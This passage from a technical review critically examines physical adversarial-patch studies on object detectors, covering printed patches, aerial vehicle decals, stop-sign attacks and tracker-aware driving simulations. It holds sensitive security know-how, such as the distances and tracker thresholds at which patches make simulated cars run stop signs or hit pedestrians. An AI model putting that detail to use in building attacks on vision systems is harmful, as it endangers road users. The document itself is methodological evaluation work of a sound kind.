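They also tested the patches physically on detectors not used in the optimisation, but withheld the results, saying that transfer was "not good enough to be reported". These are the most relevant results in the paper for an attacker who doesn't know which detector a camera runs, and even poor figures would have shown how much of the effect was lost in transfer. The pasted superpixel patches had left Faster R-CNN with an average precision of about 70%.

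### Three distances and three angles

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (April 2026) uses a much smaller grid of test conditions. Volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it directly or turned 30 degrees to either side. The researchers ran 20 trials for each of the nine combinations and plotted the attack success rates.

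They describe the patch as strongest at 1 to 1.5 metres, consistently effective head-on and acceptable at 30 degrees. The angle test is mild, since a flat patch turned by 30 degrees keeps 87% of its apparent width. Bagley and colleagues tested angles up to 45 degrees.

The distances are a bigger limitation. The paper calls 1.5 metres a far-range condition for surveillance, but the nearest position in the cut-out protocol was 2 metres, and the printed trial in the ICCV 2025 benchmark of defences used 3, 6 and 9 metres. At 9 metres a patch looks one-sixth as wide as at 1.5 metres and covers one thirty-sixth as much of the image. A high success rate on this grid could apply to someone walking up to a door camera, but it is not evidence that the patch would work against a camera on a pole across the street.

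PAPLA also worked better as distance increased over the same short range. The median fall in confidence was 0.7% at 0.5 metres, 16% at 1 metre and 77% at 1.5 metres, and distance was the only factor with a statistically significant effect. Beyond 1.5 metres, YOLOv3 could not detect the model car even with no pattern on it. The attack was most effective at the edge of the detector's range, where a small disturbance may be enough to make it miss the object.

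The ICCV trial found the opposite trend, with people becoming easier to detect as the distance increased from 3 to 9 metres. The two findings are compatible. At half a metre, the patched object fills much of the picture and gives the detector plenty of other detail to use, while several metres away the camera can no longer resolve the pattern. An attack may work best at an intermediate distance that depends on the size of the patch and the object, the lens and the detector. A test over a short range of distances can show the attack getting stronger but miss the point where it starts to weaken.

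PAPLA's angle results were less certain. The median fall was 45% head-on, compared with 11% and 6% at 20 degrees to either side, but the runs varied so much that the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). A separate test with a stereo camera also suggests that the projected patterns were sensitive to viewpoint. The model car's score fell to 0.16 with one lens, but only to 0.59 when Biton and colleagues took the higher of the scores from two adjacent lenses. At 0.59, many detectors would still report the car.

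### What the protocols leave out

The table compares the physical tests in six of these papers. For PAPLA it describes the 81 laboratory runs.

| Study | Patches | Detectors | Distances | Angles | Light | Places | Images | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 1 printed, about 40 cm | YOLOv2 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Stills and a video | None in print |
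| Braunegg and colleagues | 60 printed, 25 cm | Faster R-CNN, SSD, RetinaNet | Varied, not measured | Three bands, judged by eye | Varied, not measured | Many public places | 1,011 photographs | None in print |
| Schack and colleagues | 2 printed designs | YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, one per design | Camera fixed | Patch turned up to 90° | 4–61 lux, many hues | One indoor scene | No total given | No patch; noise in the size test |
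| Bagley and colleagues | Superpixel and older patches on a screen | YOLOv2; others withheld | 2–9 m | ±45° sideways, ±20° vertically | Controlled, level not given | One laboratory | No total given | Black screen and noise |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | Printed, 24 cm | Not named | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | 0° and ±30° | Not given | Not given for the grid | 180 trials | No control patch |
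| Biton and colleagues | New projection in each run | YOLOv3 | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | 0° and ±20° | 100, 200 and 400 lux | One laboratory | 81 runs | No projection |

If a paper doesn't name the detector, readers can't tell whether a printed result shows transfer. This matters most for the April 2026 paper, whose title describes transferable attacks in the physical world. Its transfer table comes from pasted images, and its printed trial may have used the same detector used to optimise the patch. High success rates would then be much less surprising.

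A trial is hard to repeat if its light level isn't recorded. In the tests by Schack and colleagues, the same printed design could hide the racket at 10 lux and leave it at 0.70 at 35 lux. Two groups using this patch in different rooms could therefore report opposite findings and be unable to explain the difference without light readings.

Testing in a single laboratory room has a related drawback, because the background stays the same in every image, and the 2017 drive-past videos showed how much the background matters. APRICOT's photographs have varied backgrounds, but they can't isolate the background's effect, since place, distance, angle and light all changed together.

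APRICOT did not measure distances, so it cannot support a claim such as "this patch works up to five metres". The boxes around the patches partly make up for this by showing how much of the image each patch covers. That is often more useful than a distance in metres, which is hard to interpret without knowing the lens and resolution.

The size, angle and light tests by Schack and colleagues change one condition at a time, as do the sweeps in *AdvScene*, so they miss combined effects. The April 2026 paper and PAPLA varied distance and angle together, but their grids are coarse. PAPLA's 81 runs also cover each combination only once, so a reader can't separate the effect of a combination from chance.

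Three of the studies, by Schack, Bagley and Biton and their colleagues, report confidence scores instead of success rates. An average score doesn't determine how often the detector missed the object. Suppose the average over ten frames is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. The detector misses the object in all ten frames if each scores 0.4, but in only five if five score 0.8 and the rest score zero. The scores for each frame would let readers calculate the rate at any threshold.

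Only Bagley and colleagues report testing an unoptimised pattern over a range of distances, so the published figures from the other trials don't show how close a plain sheet of the same size would have come to matching the patch at each distance.

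## Control patches, small samples and null results from aerial tests

Printed patches are harder to test from the air than indoors, because someone has to fly a drone or find a tall building. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, left out some combinations of light and movement because of the cost, including that of getting aviation approval. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) lists several earlier attacks on aerial images that nobody had tested in the physical world. The physical trials discussed here are small, and two of them reached opposite conclusions.

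### Two aerial trials with opposite results

Du and colleagues tried to hide three cars from YOLOv3, which they had retrained on aerial photographs of cars. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a printed sheet, 119 by 84 centimetres, placed on the car's roof. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long, placed on the ground around the car.

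The effect of each patch was measured as a ratio: the detector's average objectness score (also called box confidence in YOLO) with the patch, divided by the average without it. On the side street, the ratio for the roof patch was between 0.20 and 0.34. The strips were weaker, with ratios of 0.43 for the grey car and 0.75 for the white one. In the car park, the ratio for the roof patch was 0.21 on the blue car, 0.51 on the grey car and 0.75 on the white car.

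These ratios show how much of its normal score a car keeps, not how often the detector misses it. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss a car that normally scores 0.9 at a ratio of 0.51 but still find it at 0.75. Only the blue car was parked in the shade in that test, so its low ratio could come from its colour, the shade or the patch's fit to that car.

Du and colleagues used random patterns as control patches, but they pasted them into images rather than printing them. In the car park images, the random pattern cut objectness by 51%, compared with 88% for the optimised patch. If a printed random sheet worked as well as the pasted one, it would give a ratio of about 0.49, which is lower than the printed optimised patch achieved on two of the three cars. Covering part of the roof could therefore explain the whole effect on those two cars. On the side street, the random pattern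 cut objectness by only 29%, a ratio of about 0.71. The printed roof patch did much better than that, so the pattern itself probably mattered there.

A control patch is useful even when the adversarial patch doesn't cover the vehicle. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, report physical success with patterns placed around the target. But an unoptimised pattern on the ground can also disturb a detector. In Du and colleagues' tests with pasted patches, random strips around the car cut objectness by 22%.

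Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They fixed printed patches 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep, laid others along its route and filmed it from a drone as it drove around a desert property in California. They ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on footage from 22 videos and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

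| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | YOLOv3, retrained on aerial photographs of cars | Four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of them retrained on overhead images |
| Images used to optimise patches | From the two test sites | From existing collections |
| Camera height | 40 and 60 m | Mostly about 120 m |
| Vehicles | Three cars | One Jeep |
| Changes simulated with EOT | Scale, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise | Scale, for one patch only |
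| Intended failure | No box for the car | False boxes on the patch and missed objects around it |
| Control patch | Random pattern, pasted only | Random pattern, pasted only |
| Printed result | Objectness at 20% to 75% of its level without a patch | No frame in which a patch worked |

Hartnett and colleagues checked whether a simple mistake could explain the failure. Pasted patches worked on the desert images, and close-up phone photographs of the prints also produced false boxes. The most likely cause is scale. One patch was optimised at 160 pixels wide on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so it spanned 48 metres of ground. The printed version was a fortieth of that width. In one pasted example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Only one patch was optimised with EOT, over scales from half to double, which was probably far too narrow a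 range.

The two trials' results are compatible because they tested different attackers. Du and colleagues optimised their patches on images from the same sites and heights as the test, and pasted them in at roughly their real size, which is a reasonable model of someone who wants to hide cars in a known place from a known camera. Hartnett and colleagues tested an attacker who had only existing image collections and barely allowed for changes in scale. The failure of their patches is good evidence that a patch with a strong digital result can be useless from the air, but weak evidence about a better-prepared attacker. They conclude that such attacks do not seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical systems, although they acknowledge that they tried only one attack method and did not explore conditions systematically.

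For a null result to be informative, the detector must also be able to find the target when there is no patch. The Faster R-CNN that was not retrained had an mAP of about zero on patch-free overhead images, and the version retrained on satellite images reached only 0.05. Hartnett and colleagues do not report how often each model found the Jeep without a patch. Readers need that number as a denominator to turn "no frame" into a success rate or a limit on one.

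The digital controls are more informative. For the version retrained on drone photographs of a military vehicle, mAP was 0.71 with no patch, 0.71 with a large random patch and 0.02 with the optimised patch of the same size. Average recall hardly changed, at 0.77, 0.76 and 0.73. The optimised patch filled the images with false boxes, but the detector still found almost as many vehicles.

### One physical trial in two papers

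*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) adds no independent physical evidence. Its table of physical results cites Du and colleagues and repeats the same eleven ratios, and its totals of 5,225 and 2,126 frames equal the sums of the frames that Du and colleagues filmed with and without patches. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless count the paper, alongside the desert trial, as one of two independent studies that support their own physical result.

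Woo and Lee's digital tests provide new figures. They used the same detector design and patch shapes, and added a version with strips on only two sides of the car. Without a patch, mAP was 56.2%.

| Patch | mAP, optimised (%) | mAP, random (%) | Fall in objectness, optimised (%) | Fall in objectness, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 6.0 | 20.0 | 73 | 29 |
| Strips on three sides | 7.5 | 27.3 | 86 | 21 |
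| Strips on two sides | 10.9 | 39.7 | 67 | 16 |

In Woo and Lee's tests, the optimised roof patch lowered mAP by 50 points, and a random pattern on the roof lowered it by 36. The random pattern therefore accounts for about 72% of the roof patch's effect, which contradicts their view that the fall in mAP was mainly due to the optimised patterns. Measured by objectness, the random pattern's share is about 40%, so a control result for one metric does not carry over to another.

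The metric also affects their main conclusion, that the strips work best digitally and the roof patch works best in print. The conclusion holds for objectness, but by mAP the roof patch was slightly stronger in the digital test as well.

The gap between digital and physical results also varied. In the original data from Du and colleagues, the roof patch on the side street cut objectness by 71% when pasted digitally and by an average of 73% over six printed conditions. The reduction fell from 81% to an average of 41% for the strips, and from 88% to 51% for the roof patch in the car park. The digital and physical formulas differ slightly, so small differences mean little, but the strips clearly lost more of their effect than the roof patch on the side street. Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground depend on precise alignment with the car, while a roof patch moves with it.

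### A control for every rate

Shrestha and colleagues tested roof decals in a simulated city, which made it easy to repeat every measurement with a control. They optimised the decals on seven vehicles and tested them on three others, a box truck and two pickups. The 2,534 test cases cover heights from 19 to 63 metres and camera angles from straight down to 70 degrees off vertical.

The tests used eleven models, of which four were detectors and seven were segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of drawing boxes. One segmentation model, CLIPSeg, looks for whatever a text prompt describes. It was tested with three prompts, making 13 victim conditions in total. The optimiser had access to only two of the models, the detector RetinaNet and the segmentation model SegFormer-B0.

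The main comparison was between two decals that shared all 17 recorded settings and differed only in their available colours. One used evenly spaced digital colours, and the other used colours measured from the printed chart, which were 46% less saturated on average. Shrestha and colleagues optimised each decal three times from different random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance. The control was the ordinary cargo marking on which both designs were based, at the same size and in the same place. (The abstract calls this control optimised, but the methods section defines it as unoptimised.)

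The table gives the detector results from one run of each decal. The attack success rates (ASRs) cover only attackable vehicles, at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | ASR, digital colours (%) | ASR, printer's colours (%) | Control (%) | Net, digital colours (points) | Net, printer's colours (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
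| FCOS | 6.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| YOLOv8n | 6.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

The raw rates ranged from 2.9% to 6.8% and the control rates from 1.1% to 4.9%. No detector had a net attack success above 2.6 percentage points. Shrestha and colleagues write that the control accounts for between half and nine-tenths of the raw rate. That is about right for three of the detectors, but for Faster R-CNN the control accounts for only a little over a third.

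With the printer's colours, subtracting the control also almost reversed the ranking of the four detectors by vulnerability, so raw rates alone would have been misleading. FCOS had the highest raw rate but the lowest net rate, and the opposite was true of Faster R-CNN.

The results from three seeds show that a single run can establish little. The decal with digital colours did better on FCOS and YOLOv8n in all three runs, but the comparison was too close to call on RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. With only three runs per decal, it is modest evidence even if every result for one decal beats every result for the other. Six results can be divided into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those put the three best results in the same group, one in each direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

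### Larger effects on segmentation models

The same decals worked much better on some of the segmentation models. With the printer's colours, net attack success was about 13 percentage points on SegFormer-B0 and 60 on DeepLabv3-R101. The DeepLabv3-R101 figure covers a much smaller group of vehicles, because the model found only 27% of all vehicles without a decal. CLIPSeg, prompted with "a car", missed 43% of vehicles with the decal and 33% with the control, so most of its raw attack success rate did not depend on the optimisation.

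Limiting the decal to the printer's colours did not consistently weaken it. Over three seeds, the limit raised the ASR on three of the six segmentation models that did not use prompts and lowered it on CLIPSeg, FCOS and YOLOv8n. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that less saturated colours or a smaller palette might explain the improvements, but tests with eleven more palettes did not support either idea. Three palettes with different hues, but the same number of colours and similar saturation and lightness, had ASRs of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% on SegFormer-B0. Researchers therefore have to test the printable version of a patch on each victim to find out whether it is weaker or stronger.

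The camera angle had a large effect on SegFormer-B0, as the results for the decal with the printer's colours show.

| Angle from vertical | Attackable cases | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 357 | 28.9 |
| 10–20° | 217 | 22.6 |
| 20–30° | 192 | 17.2 |
| 30–40° | 394 | 7.4 |
| 40–50° | 328 | 4.0 |
| 50–60° | 228 | 0.9 |
| 60–70° | 80 | 0.0 |

Height had an even larger effect. In near-vertical views, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 69% at 19–30 metres to 4% above 50 metres. The control patch's ASR stayed close to zero at every height, so the decline came from the optimised pattern becoming less effective.

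It would be a mistake to cite these figures as the conditions under which an attack on detectors works. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 0% and 11% for all four detectors, and none showed a clear decline with angle. For RetinaNet, the ASR at 65 degrees was 5.5% with the decal and 5.4% with the control. Averaging detectors with segmentation models would have made detectors appear to have an angle effect that the data do not support.

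The measured effect of a patch also depends on the control. On SegFormer-B0, the optimised decal caused failures in 12.7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the cargo marking and 8.2% for a plain grey square of the same size. The decal's net effect is therefore 12.6 points against the marking but only 4.5 against the square. One reason may be that a realistic marking gives the model extra evidence of a vehicle. On the box truck, both controls improved the model's outline of the vehicle, but the marking improved it more. A control that helps the model makes the attack look stronger, so it is safer to report results against at least two controls.

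Pictures of successful attacks can be misleading. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate pattern for each of 24 images, without any limit on colours. Every pattern succeeded and, on average, removed 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the area it covered. The printable decal, which had to work on every vehicle, succeeded in 42% of the same images and removed only 3% of the pixels outside its area. The separate patterns make striking illustrations but, like the patches made for individual signs in REAP, they require the exact photograph in advance.

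### Twenty-one failures in print

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal with the printer's colours and stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles. A small model nearby can look the same size as a real vehicle seen from the air, because an object's length in pixels depends on its real length divided by its distance. They took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a model with and without the decal from the same position, and calculated the equivalent height from the model's known length.

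In 21 pairs, the equivalent height was within the range used in the simulation, and RetinaNet detected the vehicle in every photograph, both with and without the decal. The other three pairs corresponded to heights below that range. Two of these were attackable, and the decal succeeded in one, lowering the vehicle's score from 0.570 to 0.356.

No successes in 21 trials does not mean that the success rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent. The chance that one trial fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

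$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For *n* = 21, the bound is 13.3%. If the true rate were any higher, 21 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues compare this bound with a simulated rate of 12.1%. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would happen about 7% of the time, so the trial can't show that the printed decal did worse than the simulated one.

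The upper bound also depends on excluding one success, which is defensible because the bound is meant for the simulated heights. Including the two attackable pairs from below that range gives one success in 23 and raises the upper bound to about 19%.

| Independent trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 21 | 13.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

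The formula assumes independent trials, but the 21 pairs come from only seven camera poses. Photographs from one pose share the vehicle, distance, angle and much of the background. If the decal fails in one of them, it will probably fail in the others, so the second and third photographs add little information. If all pairs from one pose always had the same result, there would be only seven independent trials and the bound would be about 35%. The realistic bound is between 13% and 35%, depending on how closely results from the same pose agree. For a claim about vehicles in general, the two vehicle models might count as only two trials, which would give a bound of 78%.

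Large video datasets have the same problem. The 4,699 frames with patches that Du and colleagues filmed on the side street amount to about three minutes at 25 frames per second. More frames of the same car give a more precise average for that car on that day, but provide little information about other cars. Even the simulated tests by Shrestha and colleagues use only three vehicles. They calculate their confidence intervals by resampling vehicles instead of images, which makes the intervals wide but avoids counting hundreds of views of one pickup as separate vehicles.

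Across the seven poses, the decal lowered RetinaNet's confidence score by an average of 0.024 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.067), but most of that average came from one pose. The score fell by 0.150 in that pose and by no more than about 0.011 in any of the other six. Without that pose, the average fall is 0.003. Shrestha and colleagues treat the result as an anomaly, although many papers would report it as significant because the interval excludes zero.

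The 12.1% is itself a doubtful comparison. Shrestha and colleagues call it the simulated near-vertical rate, but it appears in none of their tables. The near-vertical rate they tabulate, 28.9%, is for SegFormer-B0, whereas the printed trial used RetinaNet, for which the simulated ASR over all views was 5.1%. At that rate, 21 independent trials would all fail about a third of the time, so the result is unsurprising even if printing did not weaken the decal. Bounding the rate at 5% would take about 59 independent failures.

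Measuring how much the pattern contributes would take far more work. The paper does not describe a printed control. In simulation, RetinaNet missed 3.4% of vehicles with the control alone. By a standard calculation, a test would need about 2,200 independent photographs with the decal and as many with the control to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5.1% and 3.4%.

A larger sample does not help if the attack itself is faulty. In one of the simulated tests, Shrestha and colleagues optimised a decal directly against the segmentation model UPerNet-Swin-T and got an ASR of 0.5%, compared with 0.3% for the control. The loss had risen during optimisation when it should have fallen, so the low ASR was not good evidence that this architecture resists patches. After they changed the loss function and the way the optimiser represented colours, the ASR rose to 5.9%.

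The physical trial barely tested the segmentation results. SegFormer-B0 outlined the vehicle well enough to count as attackable in only 5 of the 24 photographs without a decal, so Shrestha and colleagues report the attack's physical success rate against it as undefined.

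## Video, moving vehicles and several cameras at once

A detector has one chance to find an object in a photograph, but a video camera on a car or a building records 20 or 30 images every second. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds them in the next, the car loses a small fraction of a second. A system may also have several cameras that record the same object from different places.

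Researchers still usually score each image separately. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), for example, defines the success rate of a physical attack as the fraction of a video's frames in which it fools the detector. But for a car or a security system, the outcome that matters is a whole event, such as whether the car stopped at the sign.

### How a tracker bridges missed frames

A driving system usually passes the detector's boxes to a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into one object with a position and a speed. When a box is missing, the tracker keeps the object on record for a while and predicts its current position.

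The tracker accepts a new object only after the detector has found it in a set number of consecutive frames, and deletes it only after a set number of consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists these numbers for two driving systems and a research tracker. Baidu's Apollo needs four detections to accept an object and six misses to delete it. Autoware.AI needs three and five, and the research tracker needs four and forty. At 20 frames per second, these trackers keep an object for between a quarter of a second and two seconds after the detector last finds it.

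These rules can also help an attacker. Once the tracker has accepted an object, a patch has to cause an unbroken run of misses to make the tracker drop it. But a patch that already works at long range can stop the tracker from accepting the object, because scattered detections are not enough. If the detector has an independent 10% chance of finding the object in each frame, the chance of finding it in all of four given frames is 1 in 10,000.

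### Averages and unbroken runs

Suppose a patch makes the detector miss a person in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The chance that the detector misses the person in 30 given frames in a row, or one second of video, is

$$0.9^{30}\approx 0.042$$

or about 4%. A patch with a 90% success rate would therefore rarely hide someone for one particular second. A longer video gives such a run more places to start, and in ten seconds the chance of at least one run of 30 misses is about 75%. To convert a per-frame rate into a per-event rate, a reader needs to know how long the event lasts, even in this simple case.

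Consecutive frames in real video are not independent. A car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) moves about 45 centimetres between frames filmed at 30 frames per second, so the distance, angle, light and background hardly change. If the detector misses the object in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. The repeated photographs from one camera pose in the aerial trial had the same problem.

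Two ten-second videos at 30 frames per second can both have a 90% miss rate but give different tracking results. In one, the detector finds the person in every tenth frame, so the longest run of misses is nine frames. In the other, it finds the person in the first 30 frames and never again, so the longest run is 270. A tracker that tolerates 39 consecutive misses keeps the person throughout the first video but loses them in the second. A video test should report the longest run of misses alongside the average miss rate, with the frame rate and the distance at which the run began.

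### The first drive-by trials

In April 2018, six months after Lu and colleagues reported that standard detectors still recognised altered stop signs, *ShapeShifter* tested newly designed altered signs from a moving car. The researchers stood a printed sign beside a real one in a parking lot and drove towards them from about 200 feet (60 metres) at 5 to 15 mph. A phone on the windscreen filmed at 24 frames per second. They ran Faster R-CNN on every frame at a threshold of 30%.

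The real sign was a good control because it appeared in the same frames as the altered one. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign every time. The table gives the results for the three altered signs.

| Intended label | Frames | Found as a stop sign | Only other labels | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any wrong label | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

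The researchers did not report runs of consecutive misses, but the counts are extreme enough to work them out. The single detection in the first video splits the other 404 frames into at most two runs, so the longer run had at least 202 frames, or more than eight seconds. Faster R-CNN failed to recognise the other two signs throughout drives of more than 15 seconds. With any of the three settings above, a tracker would have lost these signs or never accepted them.

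The trial covered only one slow drive per sign and one detector, to which the attackers had full access. The altered pattern covered the whole red area of the sign, much more than a typical patch does. In 15 indoor photographs of the third sign, six of seven other detectors found a stop sign every time, and the seventh found it 12 times. Faster R-CNN, the detector under attack, found it in five, once with a score of 0.91 from 25 feet straight ahead. The car probably passed that distance too, so the attack's perfect result in the drive might not hold with another camera or in other light.

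The 63.5% that Eykholt and colleagues measured outdoors with their smaller stickers covers distances of 0 to 30 feet (9 metres), according to Wang and colleagues. This figure doesn't show whether the misses were scattered or consecutive.

### From missed boxes to missed stops

Wang and colleagues tested whether such misses would make a car drive past a stop sign. They used full-size prints of three published attacks: the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, the signs from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE, an attack that Wei Jia and colleagues published in 2022. They placed each sign beside a road and filmed it from 45 to 4 metres away. Earlier tests had often moved the camera straight towards the sign, which a car does not do. They divided the approach into nine distance bands and calculated each detection rate from at least 400 frames.

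They then used these rates in SVL, a driving simulator. The simulated car had a tracker, Apollo's route planner and standard controllers for steering and speed. The researchers took the sign's true box and removed it at random, instead of running a detector on the simulated images. If a patch had hidden the sign in 60% of the frames in a distance band, each simulated frame in that band had a 60% chance of losing the box. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

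They tried five combinations of attack and detector, with ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and reported no violations. Yet the average attack success rate (ASR) per frame was 71% for the stickers on YOLOv2 and between 41% and 53% for three other combinations. The fifth, a weak attack on Faster R-CNN, had an ASR of 5%.

The detector mostly missed the sign at distances where a miss would not prevent the car from braking in time. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. YOLOv3 still found the sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was already following the sign when the car needed to brake. The outdoor result from Eykholt and colleagues covers only the last 9 metres, where a car at this speed can no longer stop in time.

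To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues made new patches for the distances that matter, from the shortest braking distance to the distance at which the detector first finds the sign. They also matched the sign sizes used in optimisation to those a camera records during an approach. The table gives ASRs and violation rates in percent. Dashes mark speeds they left out.

| Attack and detector | ASR, all distances | ASR, critical distances | Violations, 25 mph | Violations, 30 mph | Violations, 35 mph |
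|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLOv2, original | 71.2 | 33.1 | 0 | – | – |
| Stickers, YOLOv2, new | 87.8 | 84.6 | 100 | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3, original | 53.3 | 33.8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3, new | 70.4 | 65.6 | 40 | 100 | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5, original | 41.0 | 26.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE, YOLOv5, new | 62.3 | 57.4 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

The original stickers and the new patch for YOLOv3 had almost the same overall ASR, 71.2% and 70.4%. At 25 mph, however, the stickers caused no violations, while the new patch caused them in 40% of runs. The ASR at the critical distances, 33.1% for the stickers and 65.6% for the new patch, reflects this difference much better. Speed also matters because a faster car has to start braking farther away, where all of these patches work better.

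YOLOv2 missed the sign with stickers 71.2% of the time, but it also missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time over the same nine bands, so the stickers added only about 5 points. It never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Wang and colleagues left out YOLOv2 above 25 mph because they kept only speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. This is hard to reconcile with their first table, in which the car stopped for unaltered signs with YOLOv2 at all three speeds.

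The simulation also removes boxes independently, but real misses are not independent. With a detection rate of 90.4%, the chance of six independent misses in a row is less than one in a million. But 9.6% of 400 frames is about 38 frames, and if those came one after another in the real video, Apollo's tracker would have deleted the sign. The simulation may therefore underestimate what the original patches could do. Replaying the recorded detections in their original order would have avoided this problem. The number of runs is also small. By the upper bound used for the printed decal, ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%.

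Some of Wang and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that the earlier attacks cannot affect a whole driving system. When the car braked at 3.4 instead of 6.0 metres per second squared, the original FTE patch caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. At the lower braking rate, the car needs about 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it must detect the attacked sign from beyond 30 metres, where YOLOv5 missed it in at least 96% of frames.

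In tests of an earlier attack that hides pedestrians with a patterned T-shirt, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% with YOLOv5 at 25 mph to 100% with YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph. The researchers pasted the pattern into real video. They give no rates for gentle braking or for pedestrians without a patch, so some of these collisions might have happened anyway.

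The main lesson about distance is convincing because the new patches changed the outcome without changing the detector or the car. The absolute violation rates are less certain because the car was simulated and had only a camera, and the attackers had full access to its detector. Wang and colleagues leave tests on commercial cars to future work.

### A metric and a road test for pedestrians

The August 2025 paper *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tries to build safety into the success rate itself. Its researchers object that a patch can shrink a person's box or split it into several, which lowers average precision although a car would still brake. Their practical attack success rate (PASR) applies the no-overlap rule described earlier to each person's true box b:

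$$A(b)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}(b,d)=0 \text{ for every predicted box } d\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\mathrm{PASR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{b\in G_t}A(b)$$

Here G<sub>t</sub> is the set of true boxes in image t, and T is the number of attackable images. Because of the maximum, an image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden.

Under PASR, the detector must miss a person completely, but one such miss is enough for the whole image to count as a success. If ten people wear patches and the detector misses one, the ASR per person is 10%, but the image counts fully towards PASR. In a crowd, PASR can also understate the attack's success, because a neighbour's box may overlap a hidden person's box and turn a success into a failure.

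The table gives results in percent for patches pasted into photographs from eight datasets and tested on Faster R-CNN, with random noise as a control. The researchers built their attack, P3A, on an earlier one called T-SEA. Both were optimised against YOLOv2.

| Patch | mAP | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| T-SEA | 53.4 | 32.4 | 26.0 |
| P3A | 27.0 | 52.6 | 47.5 |

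T-SEA lowered mAP by 29 points more than noise did, but raised PASR by only 3 points more. The researchers argue that much of its apparent strength came from misplaced or extra boxes. P3A raised PASR by 24 points more than noise did, about half of its raw score.

PASR is still a per-frame measure. The researchers defend its strictness by citing a US rule on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS No. 127, which they describe as requiring a 100% pass rate in a mandated test. But such a test checks whether the car responds to the pedestrian, so it is a better argument for measuring the car's whole approach than for scoring single images.

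Their road test comes closer to this. A person stood still, facing a car that approached from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h until it reached them. The patch was an A4 print on the person's chest, and a phone inside the car filmed at 30 frames per second. When the person held a blank sheet of paper as a control, the detector found them reliably, with scores above 0.9. With the P3A patch, YOLOv4-tiny missed the person continuously from about 4 metres away until the collision.

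The researchers reported that the longest run of misses was 69 frames (2.3 seconds) for P3A, 12 for the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues, 9 for T-SEA and 5 for NAP, a patch that looks like a natural picture. A run of 69 would exceed all three tracker limits listed by Wang and colleagues, and a run of 12 would exceed two.

The researchers did not report the average. At 7 km/h, the whole approach takes about ten seconds, or 300 frames, so the detector must have found the person at least once before the final run. It could have missed the person in many or few of the other frames. The researchers also don't state how many times they drove each approach, or which detector they used to optimise the printed patch. They acknowledge that the background, light and position varied somewhat between recordings. The test shows that a long run is possible, but one run for each of the four patches is not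 enough to rank them.

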